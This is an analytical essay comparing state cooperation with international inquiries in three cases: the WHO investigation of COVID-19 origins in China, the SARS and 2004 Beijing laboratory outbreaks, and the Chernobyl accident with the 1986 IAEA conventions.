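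According to WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* (2023), WHO learned of the data on 12 March and contacted China CDC immediately. The Chinese scientists explained that the data belonged to a revision of their paper that they were resubmitting to *Nature*. On 14 March they presented their analysis to SAGO, and so did the foreign researchers who had downloaded the files.

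Some of the swabs that contained the virus also contained DNA from raccoon dogs, Malaysian porcupines and bamboo rats. Photographs showed that traders had previously sold raccoon dogs at the same stalls. SAGO concluded that such animals had probably been at the market shortly before it closed on 1 January 2020, which the joint report had been unable to verify. The DNA could not show that any animal was infected, because a sick trader could have left the virus on a surface that a raccoon dog had also touched.

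China CDC scientists released their data while preparing the paper they published in *Nature* in 2023, which let outsiders check the work. The Chinese team had reported DNA from bats and pangolins, but international scientists could not confirm either when they compared the sequences with another reference database. In an analysis published in 2024, Crits-Christoph and colleagues traced the raccoon dogs' genetic type to central or southern China, which suggested where investigators could look for the farms. In 2025 SAGO called the independent analysis of these data the most compelling evidence so far of a possible spread from animals to people.

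SAGO urged China to release all related data immediately and to investigate where the market's animals came from. Tedros said China should have shared the data three years earlier.

### What the delay implies

Scientists often withhold data until a journal accepts their paper, and China CDC's explanation is consistent with that practice. It might account for the year between the preprint and the data's brief appearance on GISAID. But it is a poor reason for withholding the data from WHO during a pandemic, when other scientists could have used the data to trace animals while the evidence was recent. China CDC's scientists may not have been free to decide whether to share the data, because the State Council's order of March 2020 put publication under political control. However, no public document links that order to this dataset.

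These data support an animal origin, not a laboratory leak. If the Chinese government had been hiding a leak, it would have had good reason to publish evidence of raccoon dogs at the market as soon as officials knew about it. The delay therefore weakens the common inference that China withholds evidence because the evidence points to a laboratory. The inference could still be right, because senior officials may not have known what the files contained, and a government can withhold different records for different reasons.

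Officials had reasons to keep quiet about the animals. According to WHO, Chinese law prohibits the wildlife trade in wet markets, but a published survey recorded 38 species of live wild animals on sale in Wuhan between May 2017 and November 2019. An outbreak among such animals would have embarrassed the regulators and undermined the official theory that frozen food had brought the virus from abroad. The delay fits a general fear of blame or habit of control better than an effort to hide one particular fact.

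China still softened somewhat with the market data, going from releasing test results to releasing raw data about a sensitive site. But Chinese scientists had put the files online themselves, and outsiders noticed them. The severity of the pandemic had not led China to release the data in 2020 or 2021, when they were most needed.

### SAGO's view of the origin

SAGO considered four explanations in its 2025 report and treated them very differently:

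- **An animal.** The weight of the available evidence suggested that the virus passed to people from an animal, either directly from bats or through another species. SAGO could not say when or where this happened, or whether the Huanan market was the place of the first infection or only helped the virus to spread.
- **A laboratory accident or an infection during fieldwork.** SAGO could not assess this because it lacked the necessary records, and it wrote that the possibility "cannot be confirmed nor eliminated". It had seen no evidence for it beyond speculation.
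- **Frozen food from abroad.** SAGO found no evidence that frozen products had started the outbreak.
- **Deliberate manipulation followed by a leak.** SAGO found that natural evolution could readily explain the virus's unusual features. It did not consider manipulation a likely source.

SAGO offered to reconsider if new evidence appeared. Health Policy Watch reported that the group had ruled out the frozen food theory, which is slightly stronger than what SAGO's report states.

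Four of the 27 members asked WHO not to list them as authors: Yang, Vladimir Dedkov of Russia, Sowath Ly of Cambodia and Carlos Morel. Morel also resigned on 13 June, two weeks before the report's publication. A fifth member, Maria Guzman of Cuba, signed the report but disagreed with the decision to evaluate a laboratory incident at all. The report does not give the four members' reasons, and the terms of reference required all of them to act independently of their governments. Even so, it is hard to imagine the joint study of 2021 publishing such a report over the objections of its Chinese members.

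In early 2026, 23 SAGO members restated their position in *Nature*. ETV Bharat's *WHO Calls On All Nations To Share Evidence* (2026) quotes their finding that more than 60 per cent of the earliest known patients had a link to the Huanan market. This is higher than the joint report's figure of about a third because it includes people who lived nearby as well as those who had visited the market. SAGO had warned in 2025 that doctors may have been more likely to find cases near the market.

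The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson thinks SAGO should not have favoured any origin while so much information was missing. In *WHO wordplay on COVID origins*, he writes that its members reach a conclusion and then suspend it for lack of evidence. He also disputes their treatment of two early lineages of the virus, which differ by two mutations. SAGO accepted research suggesting that each lineage entered humans separately, which would fit fairly well with infected animals at a market. Wain-Hobson cites a Chinese paper in which one lineage evolved from the other after a single jump to people.

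The missing evidence affects the comparison between a market origin and a laboratory leak. Investigators have swabs from the market and nothing comparable from the laboratories, so the lack of evidence for a leak is a weaker reason to doubt one than it would be after an audit. But important records on the animals are missing too, and SAGO ranked only the evidence it had. Its conclusion seems reasonable as long as readers don't treat it as a finding that the laboratories were safe.

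### Beijing declares its part finished

On 30 April 2025 China's State Council Information Office published a white paper on the pandemic and the search for its origin. It claimed that China had cooperated fully and openly, and it cited WHO's two joint missions in support. It concluded that the virus had reached China on frozen products from abroad and that the search in China was complete.

China had cooperated in several ways. Chinese scientists had released the first full genome by 11 January 2020, which let other countries develop tests, and the government had hosted the joint study. China's claim of full cooperation is accurate if it means doing everything Beijing had agreed to do, but not if it means meeting WHO's requests. By then, China had refused the audits and had not released the 508 sequences or details of the animals.

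According to WHO, SAGO disagreed that the work in China was finished, and the white paper cited no new evidence for the frozen food theory. In a Chinese survey between July 2020 and July 2021, researchers took more than 55 million samples from the cold chain, and only 1,455 were positive. By then the virus was circulating widely in people, who could have contaminated the products.

Less than two weeks before the white paper appeared, the White House published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin of the pandemic. Chinese officials would have seen any concession that month as helping Washington. The web page may explain the white paper's timing, but not its content, which was close to what Zeng had said in July 2021.

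The white paper hardened China's position in one respect. In March 2021 China's own experts had endorsed further studies in the country, but four years later their government no longer accepted that such work remained. The passing of the emergency complicates the comparison, because other governments had also moved on and Beijing faced less pressure to keep up an unwelcome inquiry. American accusations had also grown stronger, and nobody can observe how China would have behaved if they had stopped.

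### What Washington has not shared

WHO has also had trouble getting information from the United States. In March 2023, the week the FBI's director publicly backed a laboratory origin, Tedros said any country with information about the origin must share it. Butler Eagle's *All COVID-19 origin theories remain on the table, WHO leader says* reports this appeal and his view that nobody could be sure of the answer without China's data. WHO later asked for the material behind several American government reports but did not receive it. Germany, whose intelligence service had also studied the question, told WHO its report was still in preparation.

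The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026. In *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the US health department (HHS) blamed the organisation's handling of a pandemic "that arose out of Wuhan, China". On 11 February Tedros told reporters that WHO had written to senior American officials several months earlier to ask for any intelligence they had. "We haven't received any information," he said, according to NDTV's *World Health Body Urges US To Share Covid Origins Intel*.

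The two refusals differ because China holds the original patient, market and laboratory records, while the United States mostly has intelligence about what happened in China, and releasing it could expose its sources. But an American government that officially blames a Chinese laboratory has strong reasons to show WHO its evidence. Withholding it makes it easier for Beijing to call the accusation political. The American refusal also shows that a government may keep information from an international inquiry even when it wants the inquiry to find another state at fault.

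The American files may not contain an answer. U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group, obtained a January 2025 intelligence memo through a lawsuit, and the government released a less redacted version in November 2026. Hart writes in *The Lab-Leak Memos* that the newly visible text shows the CIA had low confidence in its judgement that a research-related incident was the more likely cause. Four other agencies still favoured an animal origin. Hart supports the laboratory theory, so he had little reason to exaggerate the CIA's doubts.

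Much of the file remains secret. Later that month, Kamb (2026) reported for U.S. Right to Know on a dispute over whether the government could release more, in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*. The US intelligence director's office claimed that it could not. A retired CIA officer said that intelligence reports had stayed readable after redaction, which would undercut that claim.

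These releases came through American courts and politics and went to the public. As of the end of November 2026, neither they nor anything Beijing has announced appears to have met WHO's requests. In March, Tedros said WHO still lacked crucial details from China about the animals sold in Wuhan and about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories.

### New rules without a right of entry

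China has been much more willing to accept new rules than an inquiry. On 1 June 2024 the World Health Assembly amended the International Health Regulations by consensus, with China's support. The amendments created a higher level of alert, called a "pandemic emergency", and a committee of states to help implement the rules. They did not give WHO a right to inspect outbreak sites, so it still needs the host government's consent to enter.

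The Pandemic Agreement has the same limit, as it states that WHO gains no authority to direct a country's laws or policies. The Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025, less than three weeks after China's white paper. In committee the day before, 124 countries, including China, had voted in favour and none against, with 11 abstentions. The agreement covers prevention, surveillance and fair access to vaccines and treatments, but leaves the details of sharing pathogen samples to an annex that governments still had to negotiate. At the same Assembly, China promised WHO $500 million over five years.

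In a single month, Beijing ruled out further origins work in China, backed a treaty on future pandemics and offered WHO a large sum of money. These decisions are consistent if China objects to outsiders investigating its conduct, but hard to reconcile with a general resistance to international health cooperation. They also limit what anyone can infer from treaties that follow a crisis, because China could support both texts without giving investigators more access than they had in 2021.

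SAGO's general framework, which WHO published in 2024, comes closest to addressing this gap. It lists six kinds of study for any new pathogen, including an investigation of whether a breach in laboratory or research safety caused the first cases. If governments came to treat that investigation as routine, a request for one would seem less like an accusation. But the framework is guidance, and a government can decline to follow it.

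Many governments besides China wanted to keep the final say, and they had insisted during the negotiations that WHO must not override national decisions. In July 2025 the United States, which had pressed hardest for access to Wuhan, rejected the amended health regulations as a threat to its sovereignty.

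## SARS in 2003: concealment, then access

In April 2003 the Chinese government reversed its policy on severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal coronavirus disease that officials had played down for months. Within three weeks it let WHO experts into Guangdong, the southern province where the outbreak began, and into military hospitals in Beijing. It also raised its count of cases in the capital from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor. This is the strongest evidence from China's history that a crisis can make a government more open to outside investigation. SARS killed 349 people in mainland China, so the reversal didn't require a disaster on the scale of COVID-19.

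### From Guangdong to the capital

The first known patient fell ill in the city of Foshan in mid-November 2002. WHO (2003) lists an unofficial report on 27 November of a respiratory outbreak in Guangdong. According to the chronology in Peterson (2008), *Reporting Incidence of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)*, WHO asked the Chinese health ministry for information on 5 and 11 December, and the ministry answered that the outbreak was influenza.

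Officials in Guangdong soon knew that something unusual was happening. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang reconstructs their response in a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). Experts from the ministry and the province completed a report on 27 January, but it was "top secret", and for three days nobody authorized to open it was available. Doctors and journalists risked prosecution under state secrets rules if they discussed an infectious disease before the ministry announced it. The secrecy also kept the report from other provinces and Hong Kong.

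In early February, people in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, began texting each other about a "deadly flu". Provincial officials announced 305 cases at a press conference on 11 February. The ministry gave WHO the same figure that day and said on 14 February that the outbreak was coming under control. On 23 February, shortly before the National People's Congress met to install a new government, provincial propaganda officials stopped the media from reporting on the outbreak. By then the virus had left the mainland. WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003) traces outbreaks in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Singapore and Canada to a hotel in Hong Kong where a doctor from Guangdong had stayed.

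WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. Its experts reached Beijing later that month at the ministry's invitation, but waited about a week for permission to go to Guangdong, which they received on 2 April. That day WHO advised travellers to avoid Guangdong and Hong Kong, which Huang calls the first such advisory in WHO's 55-year history. Two days later the ministry began sending WHO daily electronic counts for each province, as WHO's bulletin of 4 April records. The team visited Foshan and Guangzhou and concluded that Guangdong's health system had responded well, according to CIDRAP's *WHO official says SARS has peaked outside China*.

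The figures for Beijing were much less reliable. On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that the capital had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at a military hospital there, emailed two television stations to say that the minister was lying. Neither station followed it up, but *Time* magazine published his account online on 9 April.

| Date in April 2003 | Official count for Beijing | Other estimates |
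|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 12 cases | |
| 9 April | 22 cases | Jiang: at least 120 in three military hospitals |
| 16 April | 37 cases | WHO: 100 to 200 |
| 20 April | 339 cases | |

Most of these figures come from *China's Response to SARS*, which the political scientist Joseph Fewsmith wrote about a month after the events. PBS (2003) gave Jiang's figure as 106, but both numbers were several times the official one.

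WHO's experts then visited two of the military hospitals. Huang dates the visits to 9 April, but they probably took place a few days later, since the Los Angeles Times' *China Is Faulted on SARS* places them after Jiang's disclosure, in a five-day investigation that ended on 16 April. That day the team told reporters that military hospitals had not been reporting their cases to the city, and it called Jiang's allegations "very credible". Henk Bekedam, WHO's representative in China, said that the international community did not trust China's figures. But the experts needed the defence ministry's permission to describe what they had seen in the military hospitals. Fox News reported that they also blamed a "reporting problem" and did not accuse the government of a cover-up. This made it easier for Beijing to correct the figures without admitting to a lie.

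On 17 April the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body, warned officials not to conceal cases. Three days later the government published the corrected count and dismissed Zhang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong. By 24 April China had reported 2,422 probable cases nationwide, and Beijing had the most new cases.

### What moved Beijing

The government had practical reasons to want accurate figures. SARS was spreading in the capital, and officials could not isolate patients or prepare hospitals without knowing how many patients there were. Zeng Guang, a Chinese epidemiologist, made this point in Beijing Review's *The Hot Zone* (2013). He lectured the leadership for 40 minutes on 28 April 2003 and remembered President Hu Jintao nodding at the idea of making the outbreak's status public. The lecture came after the reversal, so it cannot have caused it.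 China had no comparable need for an inquiry in July 2021, when it had controlled its own epidemic and could keep the virus under control without an audit of a Wuhan laboratory.

Economic costs first encouraged secrecy and then made it harder to sustain. Guangdong's officials had worried that news of the disease would harm the local economy. Once foreigners knew about it, staying silent also did economic harm. The *Wall Street Journal* called on other countries to suspend travel links until China was open about SARS, and WHO issued its travel advice two days later. The epidemic took an estimated 0.7 percentage points off China's gross domestic product for 2003.

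Jiang's disclosure mattered, but it did not start the change. According to Fewsmith, who cites the reporter John Pomfret, Premier Wen Jiabao was complaining as early as 7 April that the military had failed to report its cases. The disclosure and WHO's criticism made the problem public. The Standing Committee met the day after WHO's press conference, which suggests the criticism had some effect, although Wen had already called the situation "extremely grave" on 13 April.

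Scholars disagree about what the top leaders knew and what held them back. Huang writes that city officials hid the scale of the epidemic from the party's leaders, who therefore believed a false briefing on 2 April that SARS was under control. He credits much of the reversal to Jiang Yanyong and to ordinary people with mobile phones. Fewsmith pays more attention to divided authority at the top. Hu had led the party only since November 2002, and his predecessor, Jiang Zemin, still chaired the body that commanded the armed forces. Fewsmith thinks the leadership probably knew by early April that the military was withholding information but could not easily make it cooperate. The Congressional Research Service's *SARS, Avian Flu, and Other Challenges* says instead that Chinese leaders themselves covered up the extent of the disease.

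Hu and Wen had something to gain from disclosure on either Huang's or Fewsmith's account. If Huang is right, they learned something from outside exposure that they had not known, while if Fewsmith is right, the exposure strengthened them against officials who would not obey. A foreign demand for access is less likely to work when the top leaders have already taken personal control of the information, as they had over COVID-19 research by March 2020.

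### Dismissing officials to limit the blame

Hu had become president, and Wen premier, only in March 2003, so they could blame the false figures on people below them. They did so publicly by dismissing a minister and a mayor. The decision to dismiss them seems to have been sudden. On 18 April the government named the minister and the mayor deputy heads of a new SARS task force, and on the morning of 20 April it was still telling foreign reporters that both would appear at a press conference that day.

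Factional politics may have played a part, since Zhang had been Jiang Zemin's personal physician. But Meng was loyal to Hu, so the dismissals removed allies of both leaders. Fewsmith points out that their replacements, Vice-Premier Wu Yi and the experienced administrator Wang Qishan, had enough influence to make other officials cooperate. He also notes that the party had dismissed ministers before, including a petroleum minister in 1980 after an oil rig collapsed and a railways minister in 1988 after a series of train accidents. Huang considered the dismissals more novel, but he too thought that officials still answered to their superiors and not to the public.

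Swaine thinks that Beijing deflected blame during SARS as it did over COVID-19, by punishing only local officials. This describes Meng better than Zhang, who ran a national ministry, but it fairly describes how the top leaders protected themselves. The dismissals made it safer to admit that the earlier numbers were wrong, because the blame fell on people who had already lost their jobs.

This tactic did not produce the same openness after 2019. Beijing had declared its response to COVID-19 a success, so an inquiry might have contradicted the leaders as well as the officials they had punished. By the end of May 2003, the authorities had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials over SARS, but punishment can make concealment more likely in the next crisis. Huang warned that when the party holds local leaders personally responsible for case numbers, a leader who fears for his job may choose to lie.

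### Why the requests were easier to accept

WHO wanted access in 2003 mainly to help stop the outbreak. Its team in Guangdong had instructions to assess the local situation and support surveillance, patient care, infection control and laboratory testing, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2003). None of these tasks required the team to assign blame. The Chinese government stood to benefit from the team's advice and from being able to tell travellers that WHO had seen its hospitals.

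Officials resisted most strongly over the false count in Beijing, the subject most likely to embarrass them. WHO entered the military hospitals only after a Chinese doctor had made his accusations public, and even then it could not publish the details. *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that China's initial lack of cooperation had delayed WHO's response.

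The access China granted was also fairly modest. It reported daily counts much more honestly than before, but only as summaries, and the hospital visits were not audits. In some respects China gave foreign scientists more in early 2021, when they analysed raw virus sequences with Chinese colleagues. The change in April 2003 looks dramatic mainly because the government had started from concealment. It shows that a crisis can get an implicated state to correct false information and admit advisers, but WHO was not asking for the kind of examination that China refused in July 2021.

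### The animal source

The search for the origin of SARS attracted much less political attention than the false case counts. WHO sent epidemiologists to look for environmental sources and discuss the earliest cases with Chinese authorities. In May 2003, researchers from Hong Kong and the neighbouring mainland city of Shenzhen announced that they had found a very similar virus in civets, small mammals sold for food at a Shenzhen market. When new human cases appeared in Guangdong that winter, the province ordered a mass cull of civets. Scientists later traced related viruses to bats.

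An animal source was less embarrassing for officials in 2003 than it would have been in 2020. Hardly anyone had expected a market to start an international epidemic, so officials could treat the discovery as bad luck and promise new controls. After SARS, another outbreak from the wildlife trade would have raised the question of why those controls had failed.

### The Beijing laboratory infections of 2004

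China's handling of infections at a Beijing laboratory in 2004 is a closer comparison with its refusal of an audit in 2021. On 22 April, the health ministry told WHO of a suspected SARS case in Beijing. Two researchers at the National Institute of Virology, part of China CDC, had caught the disease. One of them had infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. The authorities closed the institute on 23 April and quarantined 862 people in Beijing and Anhui province.

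On 26 April, WHO's spokesman in Beijing publicly linked the outbreak to the two researchers (Walgate, *SARS escaped Beijing lab twice*). A team of WHO and Chinese investigators entered the institute in protective equipment on 30 April and again on 4 May. The Chinese members took the samples, but a WHO reference laboratory in Hong Kong also analysed them (WHO, *Disease Outbreak News*, 2004).

The ministry kept control of the investigation. It appointed a panel of seven experts, some of them from China CDC, and WHO experts supported their work. The panel found that two more workers at the institute had antibodies to the virus and had probably been ill in February. All four had worked in the same ordinary laboratory, where staff handled virus that colleagues had supposedly killed in a more secure one, using a method nobody had properly tested. Viral genetic material from the student's mother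 closely matched a strain that the laboratory used.

The ministry released its findings on 1 July. China CDC's director, Li Liming, lost his job. *Officials punished for SARS virus leak* (Zhang, 2004) reported that five senior officials of the agency were punished in all. The ministry described the outbreak as a "major accident due to negligence", in the words of China Daily (2004).

Chinese officials later repeated the conclusion in a scientific journal. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, attributed the outbreak to a laboratory leak caused by poor safety management and workers' breaches of the rules. The first author, Liang Wannian, was then a senior Beijing health official and went on to lead the Chinese side of the joint study in 2021, so putting his name to the finding evidently did not end his career.

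WHO said in July that it still had not received all the detailed information, that nobody had yet thoroughly assessed the institute's practices, and that other explanations remained possible. The statement, carried in Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons*, also praised the Chinese authorities for acting quickly once they had raised the alarm.

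This was less than an independent audit, but it went further than the joint team's visit to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in 2021. Before its later refusal, Beijing had let WHO help investigate a suspected accident in a Chinese laboratory and had published a finding of fault, so it did not reject every such investigation on principle.

Several circumstances made the 2004 accident easier to admit. Two researchers from the same institute had fallen sick, which was strong evidence of a laboratory source, whereas investigators in Wuhan had no comparable evidence. Only one person died and the outbreak did not spread abroad, so foreign governments had little to claim compensation for. The ministry could also discipline a few managers and close the matter. China was more open about the much smaller 2004 outbreak, which fits the prediction that a state grants less access as the potential blame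 grows. The ministry's control over the panel also fits the view that Beijing accepts inquiries when it directs them. But by 2021 China had different leaders and far worse relations with the United States, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered most.

### The health regulations of 2005

SARS also helped change the IHR. Member states had started revising them years earlier, but the epidemic made the weaknesses obvious. The old regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so they did not oblige China to report an unknown pneumonia. In its May 2003 report to the World Health Assembly, WHO wrote that SARS provided "firm evidence" of the need for stronger rules. It added that a threat to other countries might require a WHO team to study an outbreak on site, "with the cooperation of the government concerned".

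The Assembly adopted the revised regulations in May 2005, and they took effect in June 2007. They required governments to report any event that might become an international health emergency, whatever the disease. They also allowed WHO to use unofficial reports and ask governments to verify them, which would have strengthened its position when it asked about Guangdong in December 2002. Each country had to name an office that WHO could contact at any time, and China named its health ministry.

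China accepted all this along with the other member states. These were real concessions from a government that had treated new diseases as state secrets, but they covered only reporting, and even after SARS, governments gave WHO no right to enter their countries.

Beijing issued rules on public health emergencies in May 2003 and built an online system that let hospitals report suspected cases directly to China CDC and the ministry. Huang doubted that this would be enough, because local officials would still fear their superiors more than the public. In *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak* (2020), Huang found that surveillance had improved but that the early response showed a similar pattern of cover-up and inaction. Swaine found that officials had not used the reporting network early enough in Wuhan.

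## Chernobyl in 1986: an implicated state that reported abroad

In August 1986, four months after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, Soviet scientists explained the accident to more than 500 experts in Vienna. They admitted that Soviet staff had broken safety rules and that the reactor could become unstable at low power. People who expect a disaster to make governments cooperate often cite this meeting and the two treaties that followed within a month. Though implicated, the Soviet Union told foreigners far more than any treaty then required. But its scientists did not mention a fault in the emergency shutdown system, even though the country's leaders had heard about it in July. Neither treaty lets anyone investigate an accident without the consent of the country where it happened.

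### From the explosion to the Vienna meeting

The reactor exploded at 01:23 on 26 April, during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power essential equipment until the diesel generators started. Moscow did not warn its neighbours. On 28 April workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected abnormally high radiation, according to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance. Swedish experts soon worked out almost everything that had happened. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) reports that even the CIA first learned of the accident from Sweden.

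The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, met that day and decided to publish a press announcement, as its record at the National Security Archive shows. The Bulgarian news agency BTA describes the announcement as a brief notice issued after Scandinavian countries had raised the alarm. By then foreigners could measure the fallout, so silence would have achieved little.

According to Park, the communiqué from the Tokyo summit in early May reflected a worldwide feeling that Moscow should explain itself quickly and let international inspectors into its other nuclear plants. The Soviet reaction resembled China's in 2020. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets* reported that Moscow complained of Western "hysteria" and "political blackmail". But it also reported that the Soviet government had invited Hans Blix, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to Moscow.

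Blix flew over the damaged reactor on 8 May, according to Reuters' *USSR*. By the time he returned to Vienna the next day, Soviet officials had promised him daily radiation readings from seven stations and agreed, at his request, to provide information for an international meeting of safety experts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Gaining Control at Chernobyl, Panel Says*. The IAEA's board approved the meeting on 21 May. Moscow had agreed to discuss the accident with foreign experts within two weeks of it happening, whereas WHO's international team did not reach Wuhan until more than a year after the first known COVID-19 cases.

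### What the leaders heard in July

On 3 July Boris Shcherbina, a deputy head of the Soviet government, gave the Politburo the findings of the official investigation. The notes of the meeting, published as the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), were top secret. Shcherbina blamed the accident mainly on the plant's staff, but he also described "serious flaws in the design of the reactor", a type known as the RBMK.

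One flaw was that steam sped up the nuclear reaction. The water that cooled the reactor also absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the reaction going. Steam absorbed fewer of them, so when the water boiled, the reactor produced more heat, which made more steam. Shcherbina said this effect, called a positive void coefficient, was twice as large as the designers had projected.

Another flaw was in the control rods, which operators lowered into the reactor to absorb neutrons and stop the reaction. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When an operator had fully withdrawn a rod, the graphite sat in the middle of the reactor with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came back down, the graphite displaced that water before the absorbing part arrived, so an emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction in the lower part of the reactor for a few seconds. Shcherbina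 told the Politburo that the rods could have this kind of effect as they began to enter the reactor.

He also passed on a warning from a group of experts that an international inspection would lead to the RBMK being "ostracized". The Soviet Union had brought 15 of these reactors into operation and was building more. That gave officials a motive to hide the worst design flaws from foreigners, although it doesn't prove that anyone ordered the scientists to hide them.

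### What the scientists told Vienna

The meeting ran from 25 to 29 August, with experts from 62 countries and 21 international organisations. The Soviet scientists presented a long written report, showed slides and answered questions. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel that advises the head of the IAEA, then spent a week writing its own account with help from other specialists. The IAEA published this account as the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). INSAG praised the "frank and open presentation" and wrote that the meeting had generally exceeded expectations.

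The praise was partly deserved. The Soviet scientists disclosed the positive void coefficient, their estimates of the radioactive release, and the treatment of the injured. They also described planned changes to other RBMK reactors. Before the meeting, the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* had noted how much the written report admitted.

The scientists did not disclose the flaw in the control rods. They attributed the accident to an unlikely combination of rule violations by the operators. Shcherbina had also ranked the operators' mistakes above the design when he spoke to the Politburo in private. But he had explained both causes to his colleagues, while the experts in Vienna heard only part of what was wrong with the design.

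### How the IAEA changed its account

INSAG revised its conclusions in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). It still faulted the operators, especially for changing the test on the spot and running it at far below the planned power. But it gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to weak regulation throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. It also found that some of the alleged violations had not broken any rule.

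| Subject | INSAG in 1986 | INSAG in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | A "remarkable range of human errors", made worse by features of the reactor | The reactor's physics, the design of its rods and the unsafe state in which operators ran it |
| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat | Safety procedures forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Switching off the emergency cooling system | A violation | The chief engineer had approved it, and it did not affect the accident |
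| Blocking the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | A crucial violation, without which the reactor would have survived | Normal procedures required it at low power, and a shutdown then might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Lowering the control rods | Too slow to stop the surge in power | Probably a decisive cause of the surge |

INSAG called it "reprehensible" that the flaw in the rods had been known for so long without being fixed. Engineers had discovered it in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told other plants about it and promised changes, but never made them. The operators at Chernobyl were also poorly equipped to see the danger. The reactor's safety depended on keeping enough rods partly inserted, but the instruments that calculated this were about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

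The revision has its own critics. An article in Nuclear Engineering International by a former manager of the plant disputes INSAG's explanation of how the cooling water began to boil, which he had reported to the IAEA as a mistake as early as 1987. He had an obvious interest in clearing the operators. INSAG itself accepted that the cause of the final surge might never be known for certain.

### What outsiders could check

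Foreign governments could measure the fallout on their own territory but had much less chance to check what had happened inside the plant. In 1986, INSAG listed its sources as the Soviet documents and what Soviet experts had told it during the meeting and the discussions. It listed no outside examination of the plant, and Blix had seen the reactor only from the air. High radiation would have made a closer look dangerous, but Soviet officials could still have handed over the plant's operating rules.

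A copy of those rules would have shown INSAG that there was no ban on running below 700 megawatts. INSAG said the operators had broken such a ban, based on what Soviet experts told it in conversation the week after the meeting. In 1992 it acknowledged that it had lacked the evidence to judge the plant's procedures, and that it had found the Soviet explanation plausible and had not tried to develop any others.

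Outsiders discovered one of the omissions. The Soviet delegation had supplied data on the reactor's power and the positions of its rods just before the explosion. Some foreign analysts put these data into their models and found that steam alone could not easily explain such a sudden surge in power. They looked for another cause, and Western analysts were apparently the first to suggest publicly that the rods had contributed. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in Vienna in 1987. This is good evidence that original data can reveal what the people releasing them have left out.

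But much of the later correction came from inside the Soviet Union. INSAG relied heavily on reports by two Soviet committees, one of which concluded that the operators did not deserve blame for several of their supposed violations. The IAEA published translations of both reports in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. For six years, foreign experts had worked from an official account that was misleading about who was at fault.

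Few people abroad had a strong interest in challenging the Soviet account. According to another article in Nuclear Engineering International, spokesmen for the Western nuclear industry wanted to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen at home. They stressed how different the RBMK was from Western reactors, but they also endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error. Moscow could expect a fairly sympathetic audience of engineers, so reporting to them was less risky. By contrast, many politicians who demanded an inquiry in Wuhan were looking for proof that China was to blame.

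### What the two conventions require

The IAEA's member states adopted both conventions on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion. Shcherbina signed the first for the Soviet Union. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1986) requires a state to immediately inform the IAEA and any country at risk if radioactive material from an accident could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state must give the time, nature and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident. It must then supply any information it has that would help other countries protect themselves, including the accident's "assumed or established cause" where relevant to the release.

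These duties would have obliged Moscow to warn Sweden, but not to reveal the flaw in the control rods to investigators months later, once the release had ended. The state decides what to report about the cause, and it can ask other governments to keep the information confidential. It must answer an affected country's further questions promptly "as far as is reasonably practicable", but only to help limit the effects of the radiation. The convention gives no one the right to visit the plant, read its records or interview its staff.

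The second treaty, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), brings foreigners to the scene, but only if the state asks for help. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, that state directs and supervises the help within its territory. The helpers must keep confidential information secret, use it only for the agreed purpose and try to coordinate with their host before releasing anything to the public. They must not interfere in the host's domestic affairs, and the host can ask them to leave at any time.

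The Soviet Union, China and the United States also opted out of the notification convention's provisions that allow a state to take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. The Soviet Union and China nonetheless promised to apply the convention before ratifying it, so they did not object to reporting accidents as such.

### Why Moscow cooperated

The fallout showed where the accident had happened, so Moscow could delay admitting it for two days but could not plausibly deny it. The cause of the COVID-19 pandemic, by contrast, is still in dispute. But the fallout did not show why the reactor had exploded. Foreign experts needed Soviet information to learn that, and the Soviet account was least reliable on that point.

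The IAEA also made cooperation easier. The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency had nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft a treaty. The Option Space argues that without the IAEA, governments would probably have spent years setting up a forum, and that Moscow might have refused to attend a conference called by the West. The agency's existence explains the speed of the conventions better than it explains Soviet openness, since China already belonged to WHO before COVID-19 and still refused the second phase of its origins investigation.

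Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union since March 1985, had his own reasons to cooperate. He was promoting glasnost, or greater openness, and the secrecy of the first days had embarrassed him. In a message circulated by the IAEA, he repeated a proposal from his 14 May television speech for a special international conference in Vienna. Another Soviet statement circulated by the agency linked nuclear plant safety to the danger of war, so the accident also gave him an argument for his wider diplomacy.

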